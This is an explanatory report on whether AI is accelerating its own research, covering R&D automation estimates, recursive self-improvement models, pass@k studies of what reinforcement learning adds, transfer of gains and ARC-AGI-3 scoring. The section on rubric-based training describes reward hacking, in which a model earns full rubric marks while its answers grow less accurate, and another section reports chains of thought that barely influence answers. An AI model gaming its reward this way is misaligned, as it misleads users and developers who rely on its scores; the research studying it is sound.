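Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done, though Patel cites it as evidence of acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up anybody's time and nothing else changed, people would finish all of it in 74% of the time, a speedup of about 1.35 times (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's help with the rest of the work would increase the speedup, and the time people spend checking Claude's work would reduce it.

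In September OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, each of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that month that a person still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Patel also cites OpenAI figures showing that, among the company's researchers, the heaviest 10% of AI users went from about $1,000 a day of coding-agent use at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This spending suggests that the researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much more research they complete.

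Staff estimates are much higher. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

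Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation accounts for coding being only part of the job, but assumes that code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If agents write longer programs to do the same thing, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

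### When a feedback loop sustains itself

If AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace may double again or settle at the new level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what determines which happens. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster because of AI itself, without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because compute could still have been growing at its usual rate.

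Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. For example, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency affects further research in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, which is the direct effect. Higher efficiency also produces more capable AI, and more capable AI gets more research done. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if:

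direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

The threshold is 1 because a constant growth rate requires ever larger gains in efficiency. When efficiency is 1% higher, the yearly gain from research must also be 1% larger to keep the growth rate constant. If it is only 0.8% larger, the growing difficulty of further gains outweighs the help from better AI, and growth slows.

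Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.5. If a 1% gain in capability produces 0.8% more research, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it produces 1.6% more research, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2. The table shows what happens in each case when efficiency initially grows at 50% a year and outside inputs stay fixed.

| Efficiency, compared with the start | Yearly growth when the total is 0.8 | Yearly growth when the total is 1.2 |
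|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 57% |
| 4 | 38% | 66% |
| 8 | 33% | 76% |

In the first case, once efficiency has doubled, research adds 1.74 times as much efficiency a year as before (2 to the power 0.8). Because efficiency itself is now twice as high, its growth rate falls to 87% of what it was. In the second case, research adds 2.30 times as much, so the growth rate rises to 115% of what it was. AI speeds up research in both cases, so we can't tell from a speedup which one we are in.

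For real systems, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, and a 15% gain by about 4. By these estimates, AI research was below the threshold in September 2026, though they say the gain per point has been increasing. The 9% figure relies on reported gains among engineers, a kind of evidence METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain the calculation is.

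Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration either. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. In the model, however, growth can slow after automation if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. The elasticities can also change, so that progress accelerates only until something else is in short supply. Temporary acceleration could be enough for Patel's forecast if it lasted until the missing methods were found.

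Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities most economic work requires. The loop could improve narrow capabilities quickly and broad ones slowly. Anthropic would have ever better tools for writing training code but still no model that could learn a biologist's job. Patel replies that better learning algorithms are general. The transformer is evidence for this, but automated researchers might find mostly specialized improvements, especially if a company rewards them for raising scores on particular tests.

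### Experiments need computers and time

AI companies use a large part of their computing power for experiments. If every idea needs a large training run, more agents will produce more ideas than a company can test. Suppose a project takes four weeks of thinking and programming and then four weeks of training runs. Agents that did the first part instantly would only halve the project's length. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growth in compute, which shortages of electricity or capital could slow.

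Some experiments also have to wait for others. A thousand agents can't finish a study in a day if its second experiment needs the result of a first that takes a week. Phil Trammell made a related point in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. He argued that limits on doing work in parallel could delay an explosion in technology even after AI has automated research.

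The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. In the example above, agents that also halved the training runs would finish the project in two weeks, four times as fast as before. More capable AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more computers. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This supports the reply, but METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of these bottlenecks from the public version.

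### Judgement that no program can check

A program can measure whether a change in training improved a score, but it can't easily determine whether the question was worth asking or whether the researcher has interpreted the result correctly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

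Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models have appeared since. But the agents succeeded at the part of research that RL trains most directly, while their research as a whole did not satisfy experts. This is what one would expect if agents can gain engineering skill without gaining judgement.

Patel could reply that an AI company needs a better model, not an acceptable paper, and that it can measure whether a model is better. People can also supply the judgement while agents do everything else, which is closer to how Anthropic works now. The speedup then depends on how much of the time judgement takes up. If it takes up 10% of a project's time and agents do the rest instantly, the project goes 10 times as fast. If it takes up 25%, the limit is 4 times, which is less than the roughly sixfold acceleration Patel's forecast requires.

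In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam doubted that the acceleration was appearing where it would be expected, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's later assessment is the best reply to him because it included non-public models. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could be read as showing the old rate of progress, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found fast improvement in public models too, but also found that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

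METR and Naam could both be right, because METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks and real research projects often aren't well specified. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce, which would help to settle the matter. If that share rose while people spent less time choosing and correcting the agents' work, it would be much better evidence for Patel's forecast than another rise in benchmark scores.

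## Whether training adds abilities or selects existing ones

An AI system that did AI research by itself would sometimes have to find methods that appear nowhere in its training text. Researchers disagree about whether RL can give a model this ability. R1-Zero's steep rise on the AIME may mean that it learned to solve problems its base model couldn't, or that the base model could already solve most of them occasionally and RL made those successes routine. The second explanation is plausible because GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, pretraining limits what it can achieve, and raising that limit requires a better base model.

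### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

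Nobody knows p exactly, so testers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k from those. Simply using c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The usual unbiased estimator, which is right on average, is:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 1 of 10 answers is correct and k is 5. Half of all choices of five include the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Treating c/n as the chance that each answer is correct would give 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41.

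Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one with probability 0.2 and the harder one with probability 0.01. After RL, the model solves the easier one with probability 0.9 and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k of the base model | pass@k of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
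| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model is more than four times as accurate as the base model. With 11 or more attempts, the base model does better because it sometimes solves the harder problem, which the trained model can't solve. RL has made this model much more useful when someone wants a single answer, but it has reduced the number of problems the model can solve.

### Base models that catch up

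Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that real models behave much like this when they compared open models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with RL, using six sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics with pictures, but the starting models for those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

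With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models were ahead on every benchmark, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell during training.

On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that these resembled the answers the base model was already most likely to give. This check covered only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

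They then tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k they tried. This result serves as a control because it shows that pass@k can detect new ability.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. RL could still raise accuracy a great deal without adding any ability, because the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 across six RL algorithms.

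In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found something similar inside small models. They traced which attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, were active when a model worked on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation brought many new heads into use, and most stayed in use. GRPO brought in only a few, and often dropped them as the reward fluctuated. They think this means GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. However, the number of heads is only indirect evidence, because a small change inside a network can greatly change its behavior.

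### Rewards that ignore the answer

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports surprising evidence for selection from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialized in mathematics. Training the model with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the gain must already have been in the model. *Spurious Rewards* attributes much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model did this in about 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, and the answers with code were more often correct. Random rewards could strengthen the habit because clipping, which limits each update, tends to favor tokens that are already likely.

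The same random rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked this habit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening words, which suggests that it had seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards reliably helped. The effect of random rewards therefore seems largely specific to Qwen2.5 and well-known benchmarks. The results of Yue and colleagues also warrant some caution because most of their models were versions of Qwen2.5, although they found the same pattern in Llama.

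### Why the curves cross

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that small samples explain why RL can make a model worse at problems it is trained on, even though rewarding its occasional successes should make them more common. Zhou sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and expects the losses among "boundary" problems, which the model solves less than 10% of the time but has at least a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Its success rate on these problems is therefore between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 10.

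The harder problem in the worked example, with a success rate of 1%, is a boundary problem. If a developer samples answers in groups of 8, only about 1 group in 13 contains a success for GRPO to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same parameters, making the model more likely to use its usual approaches. The rare correct approach can disappear before training reinforces it.

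To test this, Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, applying the usual GRPO update only to problems that the base model had solved at least once in 8 trial answers. On the other problems, the model was penalized for moving away from the base model. Over three training runs, this gave better pass@1 and pass@256 than ordinary GRPO. So at least part of the loss was avoidable, though the method can only preserve solutions that the base model already had.

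Other changes to training may also help. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) steer training toward parameter settings where small changes have little effect on the reward, and report higher pass@256 than ordinary methods with no loss of accuracy. Yue and colleagues tried a cruder remedy, raising the randomness of the trained model's answers to the base model's level. The base model still did better at large k, so lost variety explains only part of its advantage.

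In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the loss is unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies and uses each with some probability. Each strategy has its own success rate on each problem. RL multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ is the amount of training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

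Suppose a test has ten problems, where algebra always solves the first nine only and casework always solves the tenth only. The base model uses algebra 80% of the time and casework 20%, so its pass@1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With τ = 2, algebra rises to about 95% and casework falls to 5%, which raises pass@1 to 0.86. But the trained model now solves the tenth problem less often, so with ten attempts per problem it scores 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the base model.

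The theorem needs two assumptions to guarantee this result:

- Each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems. Any shift in probability that raises pass@1 must then lower the success rate on at least one problem.
- The problems that the base model finds hardest are solved only by strategies with below-average success. The loss then falls on those problems, so the base model must overtake the trained one at some k.

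If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the first assumption fails and training can improve performance on every problem at once. Training can also do this when each strategy is best at something, if a good all-round strategy can replace the others. If a generally successful strategy also works on the hardest problems, performance on some problem may still get worse, but the curves don't have to cross.

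Liu's model also assumes that strategies never improve. In it, RL can make casework more or less common, but it can't make the language model better at casework or teach it induction. The conclusion that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore follows partly from the model's assumptions. The theorem explains well why selection has a downside, but it doesn't show whether real training only selects.

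### Training that extends the range

Some trained models still outperform their starting models at large k. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematical benchmarks, where it was already strong, pass@128 stayed level or fell.

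Earlier studies missed such gains, possibly because they stopped training too soon. But long runs are hard to sustain. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one run whose programming scores suddenly collapsed and others that stalled as the model drifted from its reference copy. Replacing the reference copy with the current model and clearing the optimizer's record of past updates allowed further progress.

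Longer training still can't help with a problem that the model never solves. For such problems, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a stronger model as a teacher. They sample up to 256 answers to each problem to see how many attempts the model needs. They pick 10 problems that it solves only after many attempts and 10 that are slightly too hard for it, fine-tune it on the teacher's solutions to those 20, and run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They do this three times.

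Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, RL with help from a teacher raised average pass@256 on contest mathematics 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new solutions came partly from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that RL can discover them alone. But it does suggest that a model needs very few examples before RL can start to work on problems the model previously couldn't solve.

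The best evidence for RL itself comes from *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026). They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn programming problems written in ordinary language into formal specifications in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A specification for a sorting program, for example, would require the output to be in order and contain the same items as the input. They fine-tuned the model on about 19,500 examples and then ran RL on 13,637 further tasks.

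| Result on 300 test problems | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 18.7% | 65.7% |
| pass@256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Problems that only this version solved in 256 attempts | 1 | 33 |

The RL model was ahead at every number of attempts, and it solved more problems in 8 attempts than the earlier version did in 256. The earlier version was still improving, gaining 2.7 points when the number of attempts doubled from 128 to 256. At that rate, it would have needed about 4,000 attempts to reach 96.3%, and probably more, because its gains were getting smaller.

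The reward helps explain why these results differ from those of Yue and colleagues. In 37% of the groups of attempts to write a specification, no attempt was fully correct. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for stages such as compiling without errors, which produced a usable signal in nearly 88% of those groups. They also trained the model to repair failed attempts using error messages and comments from other language models, which gave it more information about its mistakes than simply marking an attempt wrong.

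An important limitation of the comparison is that the version before RL was a fine-tuned model, not the base model, and fine-tuning had damaged some of its other abilities. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 84.1% to 31.0%, and RL then raised it to 69.3%, even though the RL tasks were all about programming. RL probably restored access to an ability the model had before, rather than teaching it contest mathematics from programming problems. So RL seems to have both extended this model's abilities and recovered earlier ones.

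### What counts as being able to solve a problem

All these comparisons assume that a model can solve a problem if it gets the right answer at least once in k attempts. In mathematics, this may overstate the base model's ability. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Guessing probably helps a base model more than a trained one, because the base model's answers are more varied, while a trained model may keep repeating the same wrong answer.

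Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. Guessing therefore can't explain most of the base model's successes, though the AIME samples are tiny. Guessing is even less of a problem in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck, and there too the base model overtook the trained one when both were given enough attempts.

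The choice of k is harder to justify. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof that it has no practical way to find. With enough attempts it would write the proof, but nobody would say that it could prove the theorem. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. A tester who allows 256 attempts will usually conclude that the model has gained a new ability, since the base model has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once, while a tester who allows 100,000 will conclude that the base model already had the ability.

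A correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones is useful only if somebody can recognize it. A programmer with a good set of tests can sample 256 programs and keep one that works, but 256 different diagnoses don't help a doctor who can't tell which is right. For work without a reliable check, making the right answer the usual one may matter more than producing it at least once in 256 attempts, which is what pass@256 measures.

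The distinction between selecting abilities and adding them is especially blurry for long problems. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

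The model couldn't learn this through RL on the 20-step problem directly, because almost every group would contain only failures. But it could learn from problems with five such steps. The base model would solve these about once in 32 attempts, so about 40% of groups of 16 would contain a success. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tested a similar idea with made-up operations on strings of letters. The model already knew the single operations. After it learned through RL to apply two in a row, it could also apply longer sequences that the RL training had not included. The task is simple and artificial, but it shows how a model can build a new ability out of old ones.

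### Whether the written reasoning matters

So far the argument has treated RL as a way to find better chains of thought. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether the chain of thought actually affects the answer. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, made it answer immediately each time, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability of that same answer after the full reasoning. If the probability barely changes however early they cut, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote any reasoning.

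Researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle. The influence of the model's reasoning on its answer fell during RL for 19 of them, and for 18 it ended close to zero. In geometry problems, the model calculated slopes and equations and then used them. In problems about rearranging the numbers in a matrix, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On the puzzles where reasoning had little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first.

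The influence rose reliably only on puzzles where RL raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This makes sense if the model can solve the easier puzzles without writing out intermediate results but needs to write them out for the others. On the easy ones, RL evidently improved something other than the written reasoning, so looking only for new chains of thought could miss part of what the training did.

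RL doesn't inevitably cause this lack of influence. Fine-tuning on a small number of good worked examples before RL made the reasoning affect the answer more, and so did an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer. The extra reward didn't reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that a reward for correct answers alone doesn't require a model to use its reasoning when it can get the answer without it.

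### From small models to the frontier

None of the models in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1, has 671 billion. Many of the experiments also used short training runs on a narrow range of mathematics. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities. Leading developers now use both, as well as rewards for partial progress, which seem to have made a large difference to the specification model.

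This makes it risky to assume that a frontier model is limited to what its base model could do in a few hundred attempts, but it is just as risky to assume that it has exceeded that limit. A larger base model probably has a larger number of rare solutions for RL to select, so even a very large gain in accuracy needn't involve a new ability. The base model may also have already picked up abilities that another company's model gained through RL, because pretraining text can include other models' answers, as DeepSeek-V3's did.

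Outsiders can't determine whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to the most capable models or selects existing ones, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models. Apart from indirect evidence such as new theorems, the public has only the finished systems' scores. The companies could compare the base and trained models themselves on new programming problems or formal proofs, where lucky guesses are rare, giving each model thousands of attempts. They would also need to report how many problems each model solves as the number of attempts grows, since a comparison at a single number of attempts can favor either model.

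## Whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks

Even if RL adds abilities, they bring a model closer to general intelligence only if they are useful beyond the tasks it was trained on. A model trained on contest mathematics might improve at harder contest problems. It might also improve at programming, science and other subjects where a program can check the answer, or at work that no program can check, such as writing a good report. The evidence for transfer gets weaker as tasks become less like the training tasks.

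### Harder problems of the same kind

In the experiment with made-up letter operations, the gains from RL carried over to longer sequences than the model had practiced. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a better-known study published by Apple researchers in June 2025, seemed to show that such gains soon disappear as problems get larger. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones.

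Critics replied that the test caused some of the failures. Moving n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and a model could run out of tokens before it had written them all. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When critics asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could handle puzzle sizes at which the study had reported that they failed. The models in the study are long out of date, but the mistake is easy to repeat, because a limit on how much a model can write or remember can look like a limit on its reasoning.

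*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. The models practiced finding counterexamples to mathematical statements, and a program written for each statement checked the result. They improved in every branch of mathematics in the study. In real analysis, which supplied only 6.7% of the RL tasks, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.46. The models also improved on four standard tests, including the AIME, although the training data included neither problems from those tests nor practice with their answer formats. The models had first learned to imitate worked examples, but their scores on the standard tests improved during RL.

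### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between RL and imitation across a much wider range of tasks. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models, and most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Gains transferred more in models trained with RL than in models fine-tuned on worked answers. But these models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment.

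They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematical questions. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another trained with GRPO and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Each figure in the table is the average of four tests.

| Type of test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
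| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(For RL on other reasoning, the published table gives an average of 60.0, but the four scores in it average 51.0.)

RL on mathematics alone raised all three averages, while imitation cut the third by more than half. Huan and colleagues think this is because RL changes the model less. It reinforces the model's own answers, whereas imitation trains the model to write like another model. The words whose probabilities RL changed most included logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

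The averages probably overstate how much reasoning transferred. About two-thirds of RL's gain on the other reasoning tests came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised the same score to 68.6. The base model may have failed this test mainly because it didn't answer in the expected form, which either kind of training could fix. On the other three tests in that group, RL raised the average by about 9.5 points. This is still real transfer, since the training questions were all mathematical, but it is much smaller than the 26-point gain in mathematics.

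Transfer also depends on which domain the model is trained in. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in each of four domains and tested them in the other three. For each combination, it calculated a minimum accuracy that holds with high probability. Nine of the twelve minimums were higher than the base model's. Training on mathematics helped in all three other domains and raised the minimum for general reasoning by 25.9 points. But training in the other domains didn't help with mathematics, and training on writing database queries lowered the mathematics minimum by 4 points.

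So developers can't assume that every new training environment will improve a model on other tasks. But neither experiment varied how many kinds of task a model trained on, so they don't directly test the premise that training on more kinds makes the gains carry over more widely.

### Work that no program can check

Amodei said that models already generalize substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides some for small models. It separately varied the training prompts, which ranged from mathematics to open-ended chat, and the source of the reward, which was either an answer check or a reward model that predicts people's preferences.

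The choice of training prompts and the type of reward made little difference to gains in mathematics and code. RL on chat prompts with a reward model improved these skills almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. Both choices affected gains on open-ended requests. These gains grew as the training prompts became more open-ended when a reward model was used, but levelled off with an answer check, whatever the prompts were.

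The models had at most 8 billion parameters and did not write long chains of thought. Training on chat also improved their mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, which is suspicious. It suggests that RL was mostly bringing out abilities the models already had, and a long training run that adds new abilities might transfer differently. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training on checkable problems alone will make a model good at everything else.

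Developers can use rubrics to train models directly on open-ended work, but a higher rubric score doesn't always mean better work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The model that marks the answers may give credit for criteria they don't meet, a problem that a stronger marker reduces. The rubric may also leave out something important. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives points for mentioning the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. A model can earn full marks by mentioning all three, even if its answer also includes a false statement that no criterion covers.

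Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of failure even with a strong marker. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the base model's. The trained model had become better at including what the rubric listed, but its answers had become less accurate, concise and relevant. This doesn't happen with every rubric, but a developer who looked only at the training score would not notice the problem.

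### What ARC-AGI tests

Most of these experiments used small models because researchers could control their training. Outsiders don't know what the most capable models were trained on, so they rely on benchmarks of tasks that shouldn't be in the training data. The best known is ARC-AGI, which Chollet designed to fit his definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

In the first version, published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, each showing a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling every closed shape with blue, and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The second version, from March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules or steps, and people take about five minutes.

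The third version, from March 2026, consists of simple games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to find out by playing what the keys do and how to win, and then get through several levels of increasing difficulty. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing a language or a culture doesn't help.

A program that tried every possible move might eventually win, so ARC-AGI-3 is scored on how few actions a system needs. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games, gives the official formula for a completed level:

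level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human action count is the median for first-time players who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the level score is (10/100)², or 1%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, level 1 is worth 1/15 of the score and level 5 is worth 5/15. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on early levels can't make up for missing later ones.

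| Levels completed out of 5 | Actions compared with people | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same | 100% |
| 5 | Twice as many | 25% |
| 4 | Same | 66.7% |
| 4 | Half as many | 66.7% |
| 4 | Twice as many | 16.7% |
| 1 | Same | 6.7% |

A score of 25% can therefore mean that a system won every game but played inefficiently. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games depends on how the games were selected. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

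### The rise in scores and the dispute over harnesses

When ARC Prize released the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.50%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

All these figures come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is deliberately simple and the same for every company's models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argue that this harness put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage because it deleted their private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters,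 the harness also deleted the oldest part.

Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet largely accepted the argument. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but not to general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier test shows why he makes this distinction. With a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained its makers' strategies, which worked only on some games. OpenAI's two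 settings improve a model's memory without giving it any information about how to play.

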